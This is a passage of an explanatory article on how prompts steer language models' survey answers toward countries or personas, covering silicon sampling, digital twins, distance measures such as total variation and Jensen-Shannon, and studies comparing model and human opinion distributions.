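# Steering the cultural and political views of language models with prompts, and what it means for using models to represent populations

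## What it means to steer a model's opinions with a prompt

A large language model is a computer program that picks up statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to produce more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and most will answer a survey question about religion, immigration or trust in strangers. The same model will often choose a different answer if the prompt (the text that a user or developer supplies) names a country, describes a person or shows a few sample answers. Researchers use "steering" to mean changing the viewpoint a model expresses by changing its prompt, without changing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Some use the word more broadly. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), for example, applies it to any method meant to bring a model's outputs closer to a target group's.

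Some social scientists hope to use steered models as cheap stand-ins for survey respondents, a practice called silicon sampling. Developers and users have a more everyday reason to steer, because a model whose unprompted answers resemble those of people in one part of the world may not suit people elsewhere. For both purposes, it matters whether the steered answers resemble those of real people. To judge this, one needs to know something about how a model arrives at an answer and how researchers compare its answers with human ones.

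### From a context to an answer

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's context is everything it is given when it answers, including the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation. The model uses this context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the next steps as a loop in which the software selects one token, appends it to the context and runs the model again until the reply is complete.

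When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option's letter at the point in the reply where the letter should appear. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. Software that always takes the most likely token will return A every time, while software that draws at random according to these probabilities will return A about six times in ten. A setting called temperature (T) adjusts the random draw by making the split more or less lopsided, without changing which option leads. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one, so the 60/40 split becomes roughly 69/31 at T = 0.5 and 55/45 at T = 2.

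A prompt steers a model by changing the context that these probabilities depend on. The effect lasts only while the added text stays in the context.

GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI built in 2020, made it widely known how much a context can do. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it tasks such as translation and three-digit arithmetic without further training. In the "zero-shot" condition, the context held only an instruction. In the "few-shot" condition, it also held solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one. Performance generally rose with the number of examples, and it rose faster in larger models. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. Steering with sample answers uses the same set-up, with survey questions in place of tasks such as translation. Unlike a translation task, an opinion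 question has no correct answer, so the model's answers can only be checked against what some group of people actually said. Researchers still dispute whether a model works out a viewpoint from the examples or merely copies their surface features.

The kind of model that receives the prompt also matters. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering the user. Given a survey question, it may well write a second survey question, because that tends to come next in documents. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and all the public chatbots are post-trained. In this stage, developers show the model instructions paired with good responses, then train it toward the responses that people prefer, and often add tasks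 that a program can check, such as mathematics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the process into the same two stages.

Post-training makes models easier to survey, because an assistant will follow an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. It also tends to make the model put most of the probability on a single option. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a post-trained model from Anthropic to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of American respondents and 83% of Russian respondents chose it.

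### One question, four prompts

One item from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, illustrates steering. Respondents choose between two statements: most people can be trusted (A), or one needs to be very careful in dealing with people (B). In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) gave this item and nine others to a series of OpenAI models and told them to reply with only the answer. The four versions below differ only in the text before the question.

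| Version | Text before the question |
|---|---|
| Plain | "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." |
| Country named | The same sentence, with "born in Egypt and living in Egypt" after "human being" |
| Person described | "You are a 45-year-old married woman from Cairo, working class, with a middle level of education." |
| Three demonstrations | Importance of God in life, from 1 to 10: 10. Greater respect for authority in future: a good thing. Pride in nationality: very proud. |

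The first two rows follow the template of Tao and colleagues. The plain version yields the default answer, which is the answer a model gives when the prompt specifies no viewpoint, although it still requests an "average human being". *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) measured defaults using only the question and its options.

The second and third rows are persona prompts, which instruct a model to answer as a certain kind of person. A persona prompt that names a country or culture is called cultural prompting. The description in the third row is invented, but it uses the six traits (region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status) that AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) took from real respondents in Egypt and the United States in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. Santurkar and colleagues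 also gave the model personas without an instruction, by supplying a group identity as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question and as a short biographical reply in free text.

The fourth row names no group. It holds three demonstrations, each a sample question with its answer, which only imply the viewpoint. Many experiments use more detailed examples. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, named the group and added five similar questions, each with the percentage of the group that had picked each option. Because such a prompt contains real survey data about the group, a good result shows how well the model extends known figures to a new question, but not what it would have produced from the group's name alone.

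### Where the human answers come from

The World Values Survey has covered more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since it began in 1981, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2021, had 259 questions on social, political, economic and ethical matters. An eighth wave began in January 2024.

Two other collections adapt existing polls for use with language models. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in the American Trends Panel of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, with answers broken down by 60 demographic groups. It covers only the United States. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,203 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey, for a total of 2,556, with answers broken down by country.

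Studies also often use two other instruments, though neither provides a sample of people's answers to compare with a model's. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede derived a set of cultural dimensions from surveys of IBM employees around 1970. The current version scores whole countries on six dimensions, including individualism and "power distance", the degree to which people accept unequal power. The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions that places respondents on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers can use either instrument to see whether a prompt has changed a model's score, but not whether the model's answers vary as they would in a population.

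### Three ways to get a distribution out of a model

A survey of a thousand people yields an answer distribution, the share of answers that falls on each option, but a single reply from a model gives only the letter of one option. Researchers have three ways to get a distribution from a model, and the choice among them greatly affects the results.

The most direct way to measure a model's opinions is to look at its token probabilities. Santurkar and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and so on at the answer position, excluded the "refused" option and rescaled the rest to add up to one. This takes only one query, but it requires the model's owner to make the probabilities available. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), most providers reveal only the few most probable tokens, and the commercial model in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts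 in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) exposed no token probabilities.

Repeated sampling, in which the researcher asks the same question many times and counts the replies, needs no special access to the model. For one-letter answers at a temperature of 1, each answer's share of the replies approaches its token probability as the number of replies grows, though studies often collect only a few. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes a version with five replies per question, which can only produce shares in steps of 20 percentage points. AlKhamissi and colleagues also drew five replies, but kept only the majority answer for each combination of persona and question wording. Nearly all the variety in their design therefore has to come from differences between the 303 personas per country rather than from chance within a persona. *On the Credibility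 of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) instead treats each sampled conversation as comparable to one respondent. But sampling noise in a model and disagreement among people have different causes, and there is no general reason to expect them to be the same size.

The third option is to have the model state the percentages itself. If asked how much a group trusts vaccines, it might answer 70% for "a lot", 20% for "somewhat" and 5% for each of the two remaining answers. Meister and colleagues first compared this approach with the alternatives using a biased coin. They told models the probability of heads and then asked for a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the probabilities given in the prompt. Stated percentages were much closer, as was a run of 30 flips written out in one reply.

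The same gap appeared with opinion data. When five models from 2023 and 2024 were steered toward various groups, the percentages they stated put an average of 23% to 29% of answers on the wrong options. Unadjusted token probabilities, available for three of the models, misplaced 46% to 55%. Spreading the answers evenly over all options would have misplaced 36%. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that stated distributions tend to be more accurate than those built from repeated answers.

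The percentages a model states for a group may not match the answers it gives as a member of that group. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared the two for three open-weight models on World Values Survey questions. Under persona prompts, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option with the highest token probability on 37% of questions. Researchers who want to estimate public opinion can use the stated percentages. But a simulation with synthetic respondents, which are persona-prompted models that answer in place of people, will use the answers the model gives as a group member, unless an outside program draws individual answers from the stated percentages.

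### Measuring the distance to human answers

Researchers mostly use three measures of the distance between a distribution from people and one from a model.

Total variation is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions across all options, and it runs from 0 to 1. The figures from Meister and colleagues above are based on this measure.

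Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far the answers have to move, which matters when the options form a scale. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question on which every human answers "a great deal". One model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", the next option, and another puts all of it on "not at all", the last. Total variation is 1 for both. On a four-point scale, the Wasserstein distance is one step for the first model and three for the second. Santurkar and colleagues divide this distance by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1, so the first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.

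Durmus and colleagues score similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure from information theory, between the human and model answer distributions. If a coin toss decides which distribution an answer is drawn from, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is how much one learns from the answer, on average, about which distribution it came from. The distance is the square root of the divergence. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common (with logarithms to base 2). It is especially sensitive to options that are nearly absent from one distribution but not the other.

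These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Liu and colleagues applied the Wasserstein-based score to a perfectly even distribution, which contains no information about anyone. It scored 0.80 against the United States and 0.86 against Mongolia, where opinion is widely spread. A model that scores 0.88 for Mongolia is therefore only 0.02 above this baseline.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

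When a steered model gives a new answer, a researcher might claim one of three things.

The weakest claim is sensitivity, which means that the answer changes when the prompt does. Answers can also change because of details unrelated to a viewpoint, such as the order of the options or the wording of an instruction. Santurkar and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with reordered options and other prompt formats, and Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings for most of their models.

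Steerability is a stronger claim. It means that a model reliably expresses the viewpoint that the prompt specifies, so the answers have to move toward the named group and not just away from the default. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a simple test, which subtracts one distance from another:

Δ = D(default, humans) − D(steered, humans)

Here D is any of the distances above, and "humans" means real survey answers from the target group. A positive Δ means the model's answers moved closer to the group's. The same work adds that the improvement should hold under reasonable paraphrases of the prompt, and that answers to questions on which groups barely differ should change little.

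Representativeness is the strongest claim. It requires a model's answers to match those of a defined population on average, in their spread, and within subgroups. A model can be quite steerable and still fall well short of this. Santurkar and colleagues use "representativeness" more loosely, to mean how close a model's default answers are to a population's.

In an invented example, 70% of people in a country choose option A and 30% choose option B. A model's answers split 40/60 by default and 95/5 after a prompt that names the country.

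| | Share choosing A | Share choosing B | Total variation from humans | Jensen-Shannon distance from humans | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 70% | 30% | – | – | 0.21 |
| Default answers | 40% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Steered answers | 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The model is clearly sensitive to the prompt, since the share choosing A has risen by 55 points. Its majority answer now matches the human one, so a study that scored only the most common answer would record a complete success. But the distance to the human answers has fallen only from 30 points to 25, because the model has overshot them. Wasserstein distance gives the same figures when there are just two options. Jensen-Shannon distance instead rises from 0.26 to 0.29, because option B has almost disappeared. The same set of answers therefore gives a positive Δ on Wasserstein distance and a negative one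 on Jensen-Shannon distance.

The prompt reduced disagreement, as the variances in the last column show. For a two-option question, the variance is p(1−p), where p is the share choosing A. It is largest, at 0.25, when opinion divides evenly, and zero when everyone agrees. The variance is 0.21 for the human answers, 0.24 for the default answers, and only 0.05 for the steered answers. The default answers were therefore closer to the human level of disagreement, even though they got the majority wrong. About 50 in a thousand steered answers would be B, compared with 300 in a thousand answers from real respondents.

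Real models also overshoot in this way. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, while about 31% of Russian respondents chose that answer. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability rose to 73.9%, so the model went from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. It also gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, although 42% of Russian respondents chose it.

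A model can match a country's overall split of opinion exactly and still misrepresent the groups within it. Suppose the invented country has equal numbers of younger and older people, and the younger half splits 50/50 while the older half splits 90/10. The country as a whole then splits 70/30. A model that answered 70/30 for both halves would show no error for the whole country, but it would be off by 20 points for each age group.

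## The view that a conditioned model can stand in for a group

Researchers who use persona prompts to study people make the boldest claim about steering, that a model given the right context will answer much as a real group would. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) made the best-known version of this argument in *Out of One, Many*, which introduced the term "silicon sampling". The method spread quickly. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) found 75 preprints since January 2023 that used models in place of human participants, and a large share of them followed the original procedure.

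### Many groups in one model

Argyle and colleagues start from the view that a language model reflects the opinions of many groups, rather than having the single bias people often attribute to it. The model learns from text by many kinds of people, so it picks up their opinions and how those opinions vary with age, religion, party and other traits. Its default answers blend these patterns. Describing a person in the context, which researchers call conditioning, makes the model draw on the patterns that go with that description. On this account, a lopsided default answer doesn't prevent researchers from using the model to study a group, because they never use the default.

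A formula makes the argument more precise. The share of people who vote for a candidate, according to the model, is

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The probability of a vote in a population is P(vote | backstory) times P(backstory), summed over all backstories, where a backstory is a short description of a person and P(backstory) is how common such people are. Some kinds of people write far more of the internet than others, so the model's own P(backstory) is wrong for almost any population. Silicon sampling replaces it with backstories taken from a representative survey, but P(vote | backstory) still has to come from the model.

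Suppose that voters under 50 make up half of an electorate but wrote 80% of the text a model learned from. The model's estimates of support for a candidate are 70% among these younger voters and 40% among older ones. Without backstories, its estimate for the whole electorate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. With backstories in the right proportions, the estimate falls to 55%. But if only 20% of older voters really support the candidate, the true figure is 45%, and correcting the mix of backstories will not reveal the error.

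This view therefore depends on algorithmic fidelity, which Argyle and colleagues define as how accurately the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model mirror those in a range of human groups. They propose four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones (the "social science Turing test"), but should be able to use an answer to infer key facts about the person in the backstory ("backward continuity"). Answers should follow naturally from the context in form, tone and content ("forward continuity"). They should also show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human data ("pattern correspondence"). Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, but ask for repeated support across measures, data sources and groups. Pattern correspondence matters most for replacing a survey, since a model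 could write convincing answers in the wrong proportions.

### GPT-3 and American voters

Argyle and colleagues tested these criteria on GPT-3, a base model from 2020, so their results are now historical. They took their backstories from real people, mostly respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters. Because a base model continues text, they wrote each backstory in the first person and left the last sentence unfinished. An invented example is "I am a 52-year-old woman. I am a strong Republican. I go to church every week. In 2016, I voted for". They then compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two candidates' names.

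The real backstories used up to ten facts: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics with family and friends, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence. The last two were unavailable for 2020.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Correlation between individual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
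| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 0.94 |

The last column shows tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how closely two underlying leanings agree when the data record only a choice between two options. The correlations are high, even for 2020, although GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. GPT-3 was good at predicting which people would vote Republican, but it got the direction of change in the overall Republican share wrong. Between 2016 and 2020, that share rose by 4 points in the silicon sample and fell by 6.5 points in the survey.

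The backstories also made the task easier than it may sound, because they included each person's party and ideology. A simple rule that gives every Republican's vote to the Republican candidate would do well too. That rule doesn't help with people who lean toward neither party. These "pure independents" were the one group whose votes GPT-3 matched poorly, especially in 2020, though Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find this group hard to predict.

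A separate free-text experiment drew on an earlier survey that had asked Americans for four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. GPT-3 produced lists for a matching set of backstories, and Argyle and colleagues had 2,873 people judge 7,675 human and GPT-3 lists. The judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and nearly the same share of GPT-3's (61.2%). They also rated 38.6% of the human lists and 39.9% of GPT-3's as extreme. They guessed the writer's party somewhat less accurately from GPT-3's lists (52.2% correct) than from the human lists (59.5%), with 33% expected by chance.

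The hardest test was whether GPT-3 could reproduce the relationships between people's answers. For each 2016 respondent, the researchers gave GPT-3 the person's real answers to 11 questions, written as an interview, and had it supply the twelfth, rotating which question was missing. They measured how strongly each pair of questions was associated using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. The values for GPT-3 differed from the human ones by 0.026 on average. This is impressive, but GPT-3 only had to fill one gap in a real person's answers, rather than invent a whole respondent.

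Argyle and colleagues did not expect GPT-3 to match individuals, and they confined their findings to American politics. They recommended silicon samples mainly for work that comes before a human study, such as trying out question wordings or choosing which relationships to investigate. The word-list experiment cost $29 to run on GPT-3.

### Adding a person's own opinions

A list of demographic traits leaves out most of what makes people disagree. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) compared pairs of people in OpinionQA with the same recorded demographics. Their agreement was only moderate, around 0.4 to 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one example, two Asian American women, both political independents, answered differently on whether gun owners with children must keep their guns unloaded. A prompt that lists only the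 traits they share gives a model no information to distinguish between the two women.

Hwang and colleagues therefore added some of a person's earlier answers to the prompt. They sampled 100 people for each of 15 topics, set aside a fifth of each person's answers as context and tried to predict the rest with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. With no information about the person, the model chose the right option 43% of the time. Demographics and ideology raised this to 47%. Adding up to 16 earlier answers raised it to 51%. When the researchers instead added only the eight most relevant answers, which software picked by comparing numerical representations of the questions' meaning, it reached 54%.

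Given eight relevant answers and no demographics, the model scored 52%, so a few of a person's views were more useful for prediction than their demographics. But the earlier answers were always on the same topic as the question being predicted. The experiment shows that a person's views on guns help predict their other views on guns, and leaves open whether they help predict views on, say, privacy. It also did not measure how consistently people answer, so we cannot tell how close 54% is to the best possible score.

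### Life stories written by a model

Real people's earlier answers are not always available. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) instead uses life stories written by models. The researchers gave base models the open-ended prompt "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 stories. In one, a narrator in their sixties recalls a childhood in the backwoods and breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk. Such a story states some facts about the narrator and implies others, such as values and temperament, that a list of traits would leave out.

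A story may never mention the narrator's age or income, so the researchers asked each persona the survey's demographic questions several times and recorded how often it gave each answer. They then matched stories to real survey respondents by multiplying the relevant probabilities. A story whose persona answers "woman" 90% of the time and "over 65" half the time scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 as a match for a woman over 65. After matching, the researchers added the respondent's demographic details to the story, and the model answered six to eight questions from each of three Pew surveys.

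The gains were small. With Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the average Wasserstein distance from human answers on one survey was 0.254 for a short biography listing the person's traits and 0.227 for a matched life story. Two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.057, so the stories closed about a seventh of the gap between the biography's distance and that baseline. With a second model, Mixtral 8x22B, the short biography did better than the matched stories on two of the three surveys. A detailed story that does not fit the person can also move the model's answers further from human ones, as Llama's distance rose to 0.270 when the researchers attached people's demographics to randomly chosen stories. The matched stories worked best for people aged 18 to 49 (0.200) and much less well for those over 65 (0.303).

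Moon and colleagues insist on base models because, in their experience, assistants write short, evasive life stories and give answers that are too positive and helpful. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) takes the same position and extends the method to longer and more consistent stories. If they are right, most of the models people use every day are poorly suited to silicon samples. However, one large study of individual people used assistants.

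### Two-hour interviews

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer speak with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project, which asked about each person's life story and views on current issues, and it made up follow-up questions as it went. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that person's whole transcript in a model's context and told the model to imitate them. Researchers often use the term "digital twin" for a synthetic respondent built from detailed data about one real person.

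The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, along with a personality questionnaire, five economic games and five social science experiments. Two weeks later, they did all of this again except the interview. The repeat matters because people do not always give the same answer twice, and it would be unreasonable to expect a model to predict someone better than they predict themselves. Park and colleagues therefore report normalised accuracy:

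normalised accuracy = share of a person's answers that the model matches ÷ share that the person repeats two weeks later

Normalised accuracy is the share of a participant's original answers that the model matches, divided by the share that the participant repeats two weeks later. In 2024 these shares averaged 68.85% and 81.25%, which gives 0.85. The model therefore got about 69% of answers right, not 85%. Random guessing would have got 27% right, for a normalised score of 0.33. Digital twins given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, and those given a paragraph the participant had written scored 0.70. The interview therefore added about 11 correct answers in every 100.

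The score can also exceed 1. If a person picks A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, two of her answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that always predicts A will be right 80% of the time and score 0.80 ÷ 0.68 = 1.18. The measure thus rewards a model for always giving each person's most likely answer, but a sample of such answers can vary much less than real people's answers do.

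Interviews did not help with everything. In the economic games, which involved real money, digital twins given interviews made errors as large as those given only demographics. In the five experiments, they reproduced the four effects that the human participants showed, but exaggerated all of them, and correctly showed no significant effect in the fifth. In a study of how power affects trust, for example, the human effect was 0.33 standard deviations and the simulated one was 2.97.

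These 2024 results came from GPT-4o. In a 2026 revision, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. Given the interview, the much newer model matched 69.4% of participants' answers, barely more than GPT-4o had, though on a slightly different set of questions. Giving the model a participant's other survey answers now worked as well as giving it the interview, and using both added about three points. The interview had been clearly better than survey answers in 2024, but the researchers had withheld all answers in the same category as the question being asked, rather than only the answers to the questions being asked, as they did in 2026.

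The revision also includes a good test of whether a prompt makes a model answer like a specific person or only shifts its default answers slightly. For 200 participants, the researchers compared each digital twin with the real person and with a simulation that had no information about anyone. Twins given only demographics agreed with the uninformed simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and survey answers agreed with the simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. The participants agreed with themselves 80% of the time. This is the strongest evidence so far that richer context can make a model's answers specific to the person it describes.

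The same prompts reduced but did not eliminate the errors in the sample as a whole. The spread of answers was 70% of the human spread with demographics alone and 87% with interviews and survey answers. The typical overestimate of an experimental effect fell from about 8 times the human effect to about 5 times. Park and colleagues warn that accuracy for individuals does not guarantee accuracy for a population. Peng, Gui and colleagues found in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (2025) that detailed personal data helped to tell people apart but did not improve estimates of the population average.

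All the participants were Americans who took part online in English, and only 2.3% had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. Interviews also change the purpose of a silicon sample. Each participant received $60, and a researcher who has found and interviewed a thousand people has already done much of the work of a survey. The digital twins are useful if they can then answer many questions that the participants were never asked.

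### What has to be true for the view to hold

The view requires a model to get P(answer | description) right for every group in the sample and for combinations of groups, such as the Black immigrants and female Republicans that Argyle and colleagues mention. A model that is accurate for Republicans and for women separately may still be inaccurate for Republican women. The view does not require the model's default answers to resemble anyone's, or the model to have opinions of its own.

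Most of the evidence concerns Americans, but recent models have done fairly well elsewhere on some measures. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested whether models got the direction of differences between groups right, giving half credit when a model showed no difference. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, with examples in the prompt, scored 82.9% and 80.9%. A statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8%, and giving every group the same answer would have scored 50%. In Singapore, Lam and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 estimated average opinions moderately well but understated how much people disagreed.

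Anyone who holds this view also has to specify which questions it covers. Argyle and colleagues treat fidelity as something to establish separately for each subject, so a model's success at predicting American votes is no reason to trust it on medical ethics. The best results outside politics come from market research. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method in which models comment on personal-care products in free text and software converts the comments into ratings. Across 57 product surveys, the method ranked purchase intentions about 90% as reliably as a repeat of the human survey would. The same paper reports that results vary greatly between questions, even within a single survey.

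Finally, "answers much as the group would" can mean several things. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of agreement.

| Kind of agreement | What has to match | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Each synthetic respondent's answer and that of the real person it imitates | Hwang and colleagues; Park and colleagues |
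| Marginal | The share of answers on each option, one question at a time | Argyle and colleagues, for votes; Moon and colleagues |
| Correlational | How strongly answers to different questions go together | Argyle and colleagues; Moon and colleagues |
| Respondent-level | Whole sets of answers, so that every real person has a close synthetic counterpart | Kumagae and Kaneko |

A sample can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a model gets the share of answers right on abortion and on taxes but pairs the answers at random, its sample will match both polls but include far too many people who oppose abortion and want higher taxes on the rich. Current models do poorly on the respondent-level test, as Kumagae and Kaneko found with two surveys of Americans.

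How much a model's answers must agree with a group's depends on what the researcher wants to do. Someone choosing between two wordings of a question may only need the model to show which one confuses people. Estimating how many people support a policy requires marginal agreement, and studying which voters might form a coalition requires correlational agreement as well. A researcher who wants to replace survey participants, and to decide later what to ask and which subgroups to examine, needs every group-level kind of agreement.

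## The view that prompting can correct a model's cultural default

People who use a chatbot to draft an email or get advice may want answers that suit the society they live in, but a model's default answers suit some societies much better than others. Several research groups have tried to correct this by adding a few lines to the prompt. Their claim is more modest than the one behind silicon samples, because steered answers only have to come closer to a country's values than the default answers do. They don't have to show how much people in that country disagree.

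Tao and colleagues argue for this approach on practical grounds, since adding a country's name to a prompt is free. Further training on local data can also bring a model closer to a culture, but few organisations can afford it. Writing to the model in another language does not help people who have to work in English and would rather not convey American values.

### Naming the country

Tao and colleagues tested cultural prompting using the Inglehart-Welzel map, on which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel plot countries by their values. The map relies on ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The questions cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities people want in children.

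Principal component analysis turns each respondent's ten answers into two scores by finding the combinations of answers that vary most from person to person. One score runs from "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and environmental protection. The other runs from traditional to secular values. A country's position on the map is the average of its respondents' scores.

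Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map from 393,536 survey responses and could place 107 countries and territories on it. They put the same ten questions to five OpenAI models at a temperature of 0 and converted the answers into map positions with the same formulas. Then they measured the straight-line distance between the model and each country:

d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

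By default, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland but 4.10 from Jordan. The researchers then named each of the 107 countries, one at a time, in the prompt and measured the distances again.

| Model | Average distance, default | Average distance, country named | Countries that moved closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
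| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The last column can mislead on its own. GPT-3 moved closer to four in five countries, but its average distance fell by only 12%, while GPT-4o moved closer to fewer countries but cut its average distance by 35%. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so it could evidently produce answers close to the Jordanian average when prompted to.

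Naming the country can also make the answers worse by just as much. It increased GPT-4o's distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising for Finland, because the default was already so close, but the prompt must have moved the answers by at least 2.23 units. Taiwan's default distance of 2.40 left more room for improvement, yet the prompt increased it to 3.94. A developer who added every user's country to the prompt would therefore improve the answers for most users and worsen them for some, and would need survey data to know which.

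A model can also reach a country's position on the map with a different set of answers, because the two scores capture 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions. It might overstate the importance of God and understate national pride, for example, and the errors could partly cancel out. Tao and colleagues add that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in everyday use. An email that GPT-4o drafts for someone in Jordan could still convey the values of its default answers, even if the same prompt corrects its answers about God and abortion.

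### Asking the model to reason like an anthropologist

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried a more elaborate prompt for Egypt, one of five countries that Tao and colleagues had to leave off their map because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. The method, called "anthropological prompting", starts with their ordinary six-trait persona prompt, adds guidance adapted from fieldwork, and has the model reason about the person before it answers. The guidance covers the person's social and economic background, values and experiences, and the time and place they live in. It also distinguishes an insider's view of a culture (the "emic" perspective) from an outsider's (the "etic").

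AlKhamissi and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of the real Egyptians it was imitating. Their hard score is the share of exact matches. Their soft score gives partial credit on questions whose options form a scale, so an answer one step away on a five-point scale earns 0.75. They left out cases where an Egyptian and the matching American gave the same answer, because those cases can't be used to test whether the model can tell the two countries apart.

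The anthropological prompt raised the hard score from 24.4% to 28.4% and the soft score from 48.3% to 51.0%. It used one reply per question, while the ordinary prompt had the advantage of a majority vote over five. Accuracy also became more even across social classes and levels of education. The gains are small, given that GPT-3.5 with ordinary English prompts scored 40% on exact matches for Americans. The anthropological prompt also added both reasoning and fieldwork guidance, and a model that reasons before answering may do better whatever it reasons about. Testing a prompt that asked for reasoning without the anthropology would have shown how much the fieldwork guidance contributed.

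### Showing the model a country's answers

Both methods depend on what the model has already learned about a country, whereas demonstrations supply some of that information directly. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) used 237 short statements that other researchers had adapted from the World Values Survey, each with a blank and two possible answers. The model might have to complete "Religion is _ to me" with "important" or "unimportant". Choenni and Shutova placed five other statements before the one they wanted answered, each completed with the majority answer from the target country, and never named the country.

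They compared four ways of choosing the five examples:

- at random from the whole set
- at random from the same survey category, such as religious values
- by similarity of wording, within the same category
- by similarity of wording, across the whole set

Similarity was measured with chrF++, a score that counts the sequences of letters and words that two texts share. For a question on whether immigration increases the risk of terrorism, selecting by this score gave five other statements about immigration, including one on crime and one on jobs.

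Choenni and Shutova first asked each question ten times without examples. They classed a question as misaligned if any reply differed from the majority answer in the country's survey. Llama3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, was misaligned with the United States on 117 of the 237 questions in English. They then asked those 117 again, adding five examples before each question. The best method for choosing examples, similarity across the whole set, increased the number of correct replies on 73% of the 117 questions. Shuffling the order of the examples gave the same figure. Random examples did less well, so it matters what the examples are about.

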